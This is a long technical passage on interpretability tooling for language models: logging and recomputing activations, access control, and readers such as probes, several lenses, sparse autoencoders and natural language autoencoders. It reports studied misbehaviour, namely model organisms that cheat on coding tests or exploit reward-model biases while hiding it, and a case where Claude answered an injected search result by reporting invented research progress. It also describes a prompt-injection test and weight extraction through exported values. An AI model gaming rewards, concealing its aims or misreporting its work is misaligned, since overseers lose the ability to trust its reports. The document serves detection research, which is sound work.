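Even DMI-Lib is limited by the bandwidth between a chip and its host. In a test that only processed prompts, the stage when activations are produced fastest, a small set of hooks added 13–32% to the running time. With all 325 hook points switched on, including the attention tables, runs took roughly seven to eight times as long. A team can set the tool to skip some requests when the connection is full, which cut the extra time from 692% to 56% in one overload test. The skipped requests leave gaps in the record, so this setting suits routine monitoring better than investigating a particular run.

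### What storage costs

Take a model with 80 layers whose residual stream holds 8,192 numbers at each position, with two bytes for each number. One token then produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB.

Saving activations at one point per layer for an agent's 100,000-token transcript takes 131 GB, while the text itself takes less than half a megabyte. Attention tables take far more space because they grow with the square of the transcript's length. A single head needs about 10 GB for this transcript, and with 64 heads in each layer, the total across all layers exceeds 50 TB. vLLM Hook instead saves the vectors from which attention is computed (queries and keys) and computes the tables afterwards for the heads a developer wants, so the saved data grows only in proportion to the transcript's length.

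Teams can also keep less in the first place. For the same transcript:

| What the tool keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 131 GB |
| 4 layers, every token | 6.6 GB |
| All 80 layers, only the last token before each of 200 tool calls | 262 MB |
| 4 layers at those 200 tokens | 13 MB |
| Only the token numbers, to recompute activations on demand | 0.4 MB |

Selecting layers or tokens works well if the team knows which ones matter. For example, Ko and colleagues give one configuration that captures only 41 attention heads at the last token to detect instructions an attacker has hidden in a prompt. But a developer investigating an unexpected failure usually doesn't know yet which layer matters, and a selection made months earlier may well have missed it.

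Recomputing on demand leaves that choice open. The tool feeds the saved transcript back into the model, which can process many tokens at once because it doesn't have to generate them one by one. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens a second this way on eight chips while capturing activations. At that rate, a 100,000-token transcript would take about seven seconds, though a single long text would probably run more slowly than Goodfire's mix of documents. Goodfire needed permanent storage only because it was training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into recognisable features. Activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens took about 33 TB after compression.

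For most teams, the sensible default is to store the tokens of every run, capture activations live only where a monitor requires them, and recompute the rest. Recomputing activations is possible only if the record of the run is complete.

### What to log, and why reruns still differ

To recompute or rerun a decision, the tool needs at least these items:

- **Checkpoint:** the exact version of the weights, with a checksum, the number format and any later adjustments. A version compressed to save memory is a different model for this purpose.
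- **Full prompt:** every token in order, including the developer's standing instructions and the markers that separate speakers. Token numbers are safer than text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way.
- **Sampling settings:** the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the starting state of the random number generator.
- **Tool results:** exactly what the model received, after any shortening by the agent program.
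- **Output:** the tokens the model produced, with the probabilities of the leading candidates at each step.
- **Environment:** the serving software, its settings, the type of chip, and any hooks that were active.

Logging the probabilities of twenty candidates per token adds only about 16 MB to the long transcript. After recomputing the activations, the developer can compare the new probabilities with the logged ones. If they nearly agree, the recomputed activations are a fair substitute for the lost originals. A large gap usually means that the log records the wrong checkpoint or that part of the prompt is missing.

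Even with all of this, a rerun may not match the original run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. In a serving engine, the order depends partly on how many requests it is handling. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between customers.

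Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows the effect. The company sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the temperature was 0, so the software always took the most probable token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

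Such routines are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. The makers of SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for exact reproducibility could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower routines. Newer designs recover part of the lost speed. *CoRun* (2026), for example, controls the shapes of the batches instead of replacing all the routines, and its throughput is 15–324% higher than that of engines that do replace them.

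A fixed batch size isn't enough for recomputing from a transcript, because the model generated its answer token by token and the tool processes it all at once. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores from both methods at 384 positions and counted a match only if every bit was the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's normal mode matched at 53 positions and its reproducible mode at all 384. On Gemma 3 4B, the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang matched at between 3 and 192 positions, depending on the settings. Qin and colleagues' own engine matched at all positions on both models, but it runs more slowly than the normal modes.

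Most of these mismatches are tiny, and a rounding difference can't change the text when the tool feeds in the recorded tokens. The difference matters when two candidate tokens were almost tied, because recomputing may reverse their order. If the original run used normal mode, switching to a reproducible mode afterwards makes later reruns agree with each other but doesn't recover the original numbers. Questions about rates, such as how often the bank's model declines an application, don't require exact reproduction, and 100 fresh rollouts are enough.

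The inspection tool can itself change the model's output. A hook forces the chip to write out an intermediate result that it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. On a small Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found that most of their hook points left the output bit-for-bit identical, but those on attention queries and keys changed it slightly in the usual 16-bit format. The log should therefore record which hooks were active.

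### Who may use the tool

Teams should treat captured activations as user data, with the same access rules and deletion dates as the text they came from. Anyone with the model's embedding table can turn stored first-layer activations back into the text of a loan application, because they encode little more than the tokens themselves. Without these rules, a bank might delete an applicant's file but keep a recoverable copy in its research storage.

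Few people on a team need access to everything. An engineer looking for a bug in the agent program needs the transcript of the failed run but not the weights. A researcher who studies how the model represents income can usually work with invented loan applications. The few investigators who need activations from a real case should get them only for that case and for a limited time. Permission to change activations should be separate from permission to read them. For instance, vLLM Hook lets a developer set the steering method and strength for each request. This is useful in an experiment, but a mistake on the bank's live system could alter real loan decisions.

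The tool also needs its own audit log. For every query, the log should record who ran it, on which conversation, at which hook points, whether it changed anything, and how much data left the system. The people who use the tool shouldn't be able to edit the log. The log protects customers from employees who might look through their conversations out of curiosity, and it lets an investigator rule out a colleague's forgotten experiment as the cause of a strange decision.

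Outside researchers and auditors can often do their work without receiving the weights. With NDIF, the researcher sends a graph of operations, and the server runs it alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked for. Users can't alter the shared model, and they need authorisation from whoever published it. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal system Garçon lets researchers run any code on the model. This is more flexible, but it makes sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

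Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when outsiders can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Withholding the weight file isn't enough to prevent copying, since some exported values can reveal the weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with 8,192 columns, 8,192 sufficiently different inputs and their outputs are in principle enough to calculate the whole matrix. One long transcript contains many more inputs than that. The server should therefore limit exports and, where possible, return a finished result, such as the change in the score for "decline", instead of the activations used to calculate it.

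A strict limit can also block legitimate work, and a company might use security as an excuse to refuse awkward requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides. They also propose letting auditors work inside the company's secure rooms, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Auditors there could use the weights directly, with less risk that a copy leaves the building, but they would have to travel and the company would have to host them.

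## Reading an internal state as words and features

A hook gives the developer a raw activation, which in the bank's model might be 8,192 unlabelled numbers for one token at one layer. To find out whether they encode the applicant's parental leave, the developer needs a reader, a tool that turns an activation into something a person can recognise.

Tools that read internal states work because a concept often behaves roughly like a direction in activation space. Adding a vector in that direction strengthens the concept, and the dot product of the vector with an activation measures how much of the concept is present. The tools differ in where their directions come from, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

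### Linear probes

A linear probe is useful when the developer already knows what to look for. It answers one yes-or-no question about an activation h:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is a direction, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. To train a probe for parental leave, the bank could collect 1,000 applications that mention leave and 1,000 that don't, and save the activation at the last token of each. An optimiser adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the applications that mention leave and close to 0 for the rest. If activations had only three numbers, a probe with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2 would give the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.7, which is a probability of 67%. A simpler variant uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as w.

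Probes take little compute to train, but a successful probe shows only that the information is in the activation, not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that differs between the groups, such as childcare costs, which are probably higher for applicants on parental leave. The bank can reduce this risk by training the probe on pairs of applications that are identical except for the line about leave.

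### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes the activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the model's final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, whose scores are also called logits, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

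*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can continue with the number of legs. In the lower layers, the lens listed ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

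The model may have identified the spider well before layer 26. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the final layer, which is less true of layers further from the output. In early layers the lens often produces fragments of words, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the model hasn't identified anything yet.

The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a separate linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the output well, but this makes it less useful for inspection. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model and never ranked Mars first.

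### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. This lens also uses one matrix per layer, but the matrix is calculated from the model's derivatives instead of being trained to predict the output.

These are the derivatives ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), which link a small change at one layer to the final layer. They form a matrix called the Jacobian, and multiplying it by W_U gives the approximate effect of such a change on the score of every token. But a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general disposition to put a concept into words, and the use it makes of the concept in that prompt. These invented figures show what happens when the developer adds a little of the "spider" direction in four unrelated texts:

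| Subject of the text | Change in "spider" | Change in "eight" | Change in "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs an animal has | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| What webs consist of | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Common fears | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden pests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

In the text about legs, "eight" rises most, because the model is using the spider to count legs. On average "spider" rises most, because it is the only word that the direction promotes everywhere. With a thousand texts, the effects specific to one of them would almost disappear. The lens therefore uses the average:

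J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Sorting the tokens by score lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Including later positions matters a good deal. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves information about basketball, among other things, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, notes that versions of the lens limited to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. The review also explains why derivatives work better than a trained map. A trained map learns what usually follows from a concept, including conclusions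 the model hasn't reached yet, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text needs one backward pass, the calculation that produces derivatives, for every number in the residual stream, which would mean 8,192 passes per text for the bank's model. But far fewer texts are enough. Ten produced a better lens than the logit and tuned lenses, and the outside reviewer fitted one to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four texts and eight chips. Once a team has the matrices, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the unembedding.

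On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of problems in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than the other lenses on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and larger on tasks such as planning a rhyme.

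*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result for an older, much smaller model. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested. But the original paper also found the Jacobian lens the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. A developer who wants to predict the model's output has little reason to use it, unless they are interested in words beyond the next token.

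### What the Jacobian lens found in Claude

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the lens listed "ERROR" when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. If a developer's coding agent doesn't mention a bug but "ERROR" appears at the faulty line, the model probably noticed the bug, and the developer could then look for the reason it didn't mention it.

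Another case concerned prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text that it reads. An automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude left these claims out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. At the search results, the lens listed "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison", so Claude had probably taken them for an attack. A developer who saw only the text might suspect Claude of protecting Anthropic's reputation, and the outside reviewer wrote that the attack explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading. That explanation accounts for the omission but not for the invented progress.

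Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One had learned to cheat on programming tests and then begun to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its answer begin with "I", and read the activation at that token. For a request to write a function that checks credit card numbers, the lens's word list included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a comparison model without this training, the list included "code", "request" and "prompt". The lens showed nothing unusual on requests unrelated to coding, so a team that checked only general conversation would have missed the problem.

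The other model organism had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this from users. One supposed bias favoured recipes with chocolate. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens did not show either word in the model organism.

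The review rates the second result higher because the hidden aim had taken many researchers a while to uncover, while the cheating model's broad misbehaviour is, according to the review, probably easy to detect by other means. The review adds that training a model organism may leave it thinking about its narrow subject all the time, in which case a flaw that arose in ordinary training could be much harder to see.

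In a comment below the review, a reader reports testing the lens on a Qwen model that followed hints without saying so. The lens didn't find false patterns in control cases. It scored 0.746 at detecting the hidden behaviour, against 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. A single comment is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the review's overall judgement that the lens is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

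### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "blackmail" as the fragment "black", which a developer could easily overlook. The concepts it can show therefore vary between models. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each represent a whole phrase, and the outside reviewer's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when Qwen 3.6 27B processed ambiguous sentences. An English-language model might process ambiguity in the same way but have no single token for it.

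Gurnee and colleagues extended the method to longer words with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages and calculated a direction for the word:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ_w is the average activation for the word, μ is the average for all words, and Σ measures how activations normally vary, so common variation counts for less. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. For longer ideas, a developer needs a tool that writes phrases or sentences.

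The output is also an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs, but the lens doesn't show how the model connects the words. Some lists make no sense, and nearly all of them are noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or the lens is unable to read them.

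Even in the middle layers, the lens covers only a small part of the model's state. About 25 of the lens's directions are typically clearly active at once, and they explain no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with probes built to ignore those directions. When they told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens, but the probe for Python code hardly moved. In another test, Claude's activations encoded the tense of a past-tense sentence without the word "past" being ready for use. The probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

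A list without suspicious words is therefore poor evidence that a model is behaving well. The lens cannot read much of a model's routine processing, and the paper warns that it might also miss a thoroughly practised bad habit. If the bank's model has learned to automatically mark down applicants who took parental leave, the word "leave" may never appear in the list.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't rely on a list of words or on labelled examples. It assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and learns the dictionary from millions or billions of activations:

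f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line calculates how strongly each feature is active, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions, scaled by those strengths. The directions are the columns of W_dec, each fixed at length 1. Training minimises the loss, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

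For example, an SAE might have to rebuild the activation h = (3, 4) from a dictionary with three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can do so exactly by using the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or the third alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a direction that matches a recurring pattern over a combination of several others.

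The dictionary usually has far more features than the activation has numbers, because models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions. A single neuron in one small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a layer of 512 neurons, an SAE found more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

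After training, each feature has only a number. To label one, a developer runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages where the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. The tokens whose scores the feature raises are another clue. A dictionary has too many features to label by hand, so language models now write most labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that writes labels and scores them. One way to score a label is to test whether a model given only the label can pick out the texts that activate the feature.

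Feature labels are easy to get wrong. On one Neuronpedia page, two language models label the same feature of Gemma 2 27B differently. One label is "improved [noun]", meaning the word followed by a noun, and the other mentions only the adjective "improved". That difference matters little, but a feature labelled "parental leave" might respond to any gap in employment, and the bank would then fix the wrong fault. Looking at the strongest examples may not reveal the error, because a feature can respond to other things when it is only weakly active. A developer who looks only at features will also miss whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

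The advantage of an SAE is its coverage. Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE features with the Jacobian lens and found that, excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary clearly matched lens words at any layer. Many of the other features track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. These don't help find a hidden motive, but they could help a developer whose model keeps garbling references. However, training an SAE can require a lot of storage. Goodfire stored 33 TB of activations to train one on a single layer.

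### Single neurons and independent components

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this view was too pessimistic. It shows that the neurons in a model's feed-forward networks are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and uses them to trace how a model arrives at an output. If a few neurons are enough to account for a result, a team can skip training an SAE and avoid its reconstruction errors.

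However, even a small set of neurons can be hard to label, because one neuron can have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that sorts the texts activating a neuron into separate groups and refines a description of each group. The system uncovered these hidden meanings, and its descriptions matched the neurons' activity much better than those written in a single pass. A developer can therefore treat neurons as convenient parts to trace, but should expect some to need several labels.

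Independent component analysis (ICA) also finds directions without training an SAE. It looks for directions along which the activations don't follow a bell curve. Activations along a random direction tend to follow a bell curve because they mix many small influences, while activations along a direction that stands for a concept are near zero on most tokens and large on a few. A common measure of how far activations depart from a bell curve is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve. If the activation along a direction is 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, the excess kurtosis is about 95.

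*ICA Lens* (2026) applies this to language models. When the researchers used a few directions at a time to detect a concept, ICA directions were highly competitive with SAE features and consistently better than those from principal component analysis, which looks for directions with the most variation. ICA directions tended to respond across a set of related words, while SAE features more often responded to particular tokens. Some ICA directions had no close match in the SAE. But standard ICA can't find more components than the activation has numbers, so it can find at most 2,304 per layer in Gemma 2 2B. *ICA Lens* therefore recommends ICA for a first look and SAEs for finer detail.

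Both approaches are now easy to try. In a November 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia announced an ICA lens and 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

### Designing the display

Reading a 100,000-token transcript at 25 layers produces 2.5 million lists of words. What a developer notices in them depends heavily on the interface.

Gurnee and colleagues built a viewer for their own research that shows, in a table, the top word at each layer and token position. Selecting a position displays the full word lists for every layer, and selecting a layer displays them for every position. A developer can also pin a word and follow its rank through the whole table. In one example, the prompt told Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. Claude's answer contained only the count, but the ranks of the pinned words "halfway" and "done" tracked its progress, and "thoughts" and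 "consciousness" ranked high until the last few layers, where candidates for the next token replaced them.

Pinning can mislead a developer who already has a theory, because almost any word will rank high somewhere in 2.5 million lists. A good tool would therefore add unrelated words for comparison. To measure whether Claude suspected it was in a test, the researchers averaged the scores of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average score of 100 control words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The tool should also group variants of a pinned word, since "fake", "Fake" and the Chinese word for "fake" are different tokens.

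SAE labels need links to the text behind them. Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 3 27B feature labelled "the concept of drift" lists the model that wrote the label and the source of the examples, 238,145 prompts from two collections of chat conversations. The source matters because ordinary chat might contain no good examples for a feature that represents a rare legal term. Developers can also type their own text into a feature's page and see whether the feature responds as expected from its label. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* describes this as a weak form of red teaming, or deliberately trying to prove something wrong.

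Side-by-side views make small differences easier to spot. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message from someone whose pain had gone after they took Tylenol. The dose was a standard 1,000 mg in one and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. At the same word in both messages, the lens listed "safe" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. A version of the model from before its training as an assistant produced "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. With only the 8,000 mg message, a developer couldn't tell whether the warning was a response to the dose or to any mention of medicine.

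Language models can do some of the searching. When the researchers gave the lens to an automated investigator, they told it to look for themes instead of sentences, to trust an idea more if it recurred across layers or nearby tokens, and to quote the relevant list exactly so that its evidence could be checked. These rules would also help a person reading the table.

Teams that work with open models can use much of this without building it. By July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B. In October, the site announced an improved version called J++.

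### Choosing a reader

The choice depends mainly on how much the developer already knows.

| Question | Reader to try first | How to check the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does this layer contain a particular fact? | Linear probe | Test it on pairs that differ only in that fact |
| Which answer is taking shape in the last layers? | Logit lens | Compare it with the model's actual token probabilities |
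| What is the model working with that the text doesn't mention? | Jacobian lens | Look at nearby layers and positions, and at control words |
| What else is there, including things without a one-word name? | SAE, if one exists for the model | Read weak examples as well as strong ones |
| The same, but without an SAE | ICA lens or single neurons | Try new texts that should and shouldn't activate the direction |

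For the refused loan, the bank could start with the Jacobian lens, because it may reveal a reason that nobody has thought of. The developer would run the application with and without the line about parental leave and compare the lens's lists of words just before the verdict. If "leave", "baby" or "absence" appears only for the original application, the developer has a possible reason to investigate. If no such word appears, a probe trained on matched pairs can still show whether the information about parental leave has reached that point.

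If the probe finds the leave and the lens doesn't, the model may be using the leave through an automatic process that the lens can't read, or it may be carrying the information without using it. To find out which, the developer has to remove the probe's direction from the activation, run the application again, and see whether the refusals become less frequent.

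## Translating an internal state into sentences

The Jacobian lens lists words without showing how they are connected. If it lists "leave", "income" and "risk" just before the bank's model declines the application, the model may have treated the applicant as a risk because of her parental leave, or treated her income as safe despite it.

A developer can get whole sentences by training a second model to describe activations, training one to answer questions about them, or asking the bank's model directly. All three methods produce fluent text that mixes false statements with correct ones.

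### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

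The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and its only input is the verbalizer's text.

z = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(z)

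loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation with the smallest error. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression.

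Training can't start from plain copies, because a copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. Some early runs started this way and ended in garbled text even though their FVE rose, since the loss doesn't require readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm-start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at a random point and asked what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the guesses. The warm-start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

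NLAs take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 chips. Each explanation can run to about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of an agent's 100,000-token transcript would mean generating about 50 million tokens. Explaining only the last token before each of 200 tool calls would take about 100,000 tokens.

Another way to reduce computation is to average the activations over a stretch of text and explain the average. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this works better for some questions than others. When Qwen3-8B made up a fact because a tool was broken, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging over a wider window caught them more often, until the window extended beyond the passage. A secret word the model had learned to hide showed up mainly at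 the start of its answer, so averaging diluted the signal.

### Checks for hidden codes

A high FVE could also come from a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "Tuesday" whenever a text is about a bakery, and the reconstructor might learn that "Tuesday" means a bakery. To look for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the parts of explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. If the information depended on particular words or their order, the FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only a little, and the gap between the original and altered explanations didn't widen during training.

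But these rewrites keep the facts, so they would also preserve a code made of false facts. The French translation would still place the bakery on a Tuesday. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in a small synthetic setting, where fixed templates made every claim checkable. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Replacing the reconstructor with an independently trained one exposed the code, because the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Any team that trains its own NLA could run the same check.

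Dingeto also tested an NLA that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, replacing one specific claim at a time in its explanations with a false one. Only about 2% of 1,517 replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing and became poor when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depended on the gist of the text. A good FVE is therefore weak evidence that any single sentence in an explanation is true.

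### One explanation, claim by claim

Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". For the activation at the line break that followed, the verbalizer wrote five paragraphs. Their main claims were:

| Claim in the explanation | Compared with the text |
|---|---|
| The text is a limerick or other humorous poem | Right about the verse, wrong about the limerick |
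| It contains the words "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" | False quotation, but the right subject |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | Invented |
| Somebody asks, "Can you fix this poem?" | Invented |
| It mentions a white jacket and painting in the summer | Invented, and unrelated to the text |
| The carrot line is the second of two | False, it is the first |
| The text ends with "rabbit" and a new line | Right about the new line, but the last word is "it" |
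| The poem is probably about a rabbit | The text doesn't mention one |

The explanation may still be useful despite its invented header, because the rabbit appears in all five paragraphs and Claude did end its next line with "rabbit". But the verbalizer is also a language model and could have inferred the rabbit from the mention of a carrot, so the match doesn't prove that Claude's internal state already contained the rhyme at the line break. In an experiment that gives better evidence, the researchers edited the explanation and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions, which often changed the rhyme.

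### How much of an explanation is invented

This mixture of a correct theme and false details is typical. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

NLAs for smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to check explanations from four released NLAs against the source texts. The sources contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims it checked. The explanations still contained a lot of real information, since a judge that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates about 97–99% of the time.

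This can happen because a false detail can improve reconstruction if it is related to the text. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA mentioned a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text doesn't name. The title may well bring the reconstructor closer to the right activation than a vague phrase would. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction most, and removing a false but related claim hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to check whether a single claim was true.

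Zhang and Turner tested whether an NLA can reach a high FVE with false explanations. They told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start guesses false, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on those guesses. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Training did remove text that carried no information. When all of Claude's guesses ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 training steps.

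More training did not markedly reduce the problem in any of three studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Zhang and Turner saw the plausible share in their normal NLA fall from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues found that invention increased as reconstruction improved, on three open models. The studies used different models and judges, so the trend may depend on the set-up.

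An obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 training steps, and accuracy improved substantially, but when they did it throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the normal NLA named the wrong universities, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language". The second explanation has no clear error, but it adds little to what a developer could see by glancing at the notice.

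Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction task to reward an explanation for narrowing down the range of activations it could describe. The standard method rewards only a single best estimate of the activation. On Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% while keeping about the same amount of useful information.

All these percentages are for claims about the text, which a judge can check. Developers usually care more about what the model is doing with the text, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the reconstruction test doesn't verify claims about that. Suppose an explanation states that the model has noticed the parental leave and is holding it against the applicant. The mention of the leave may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, even if the rest of the sentence is false.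 Only an experiment that changes the activation can test whether the model is holding the leave against the applicant.

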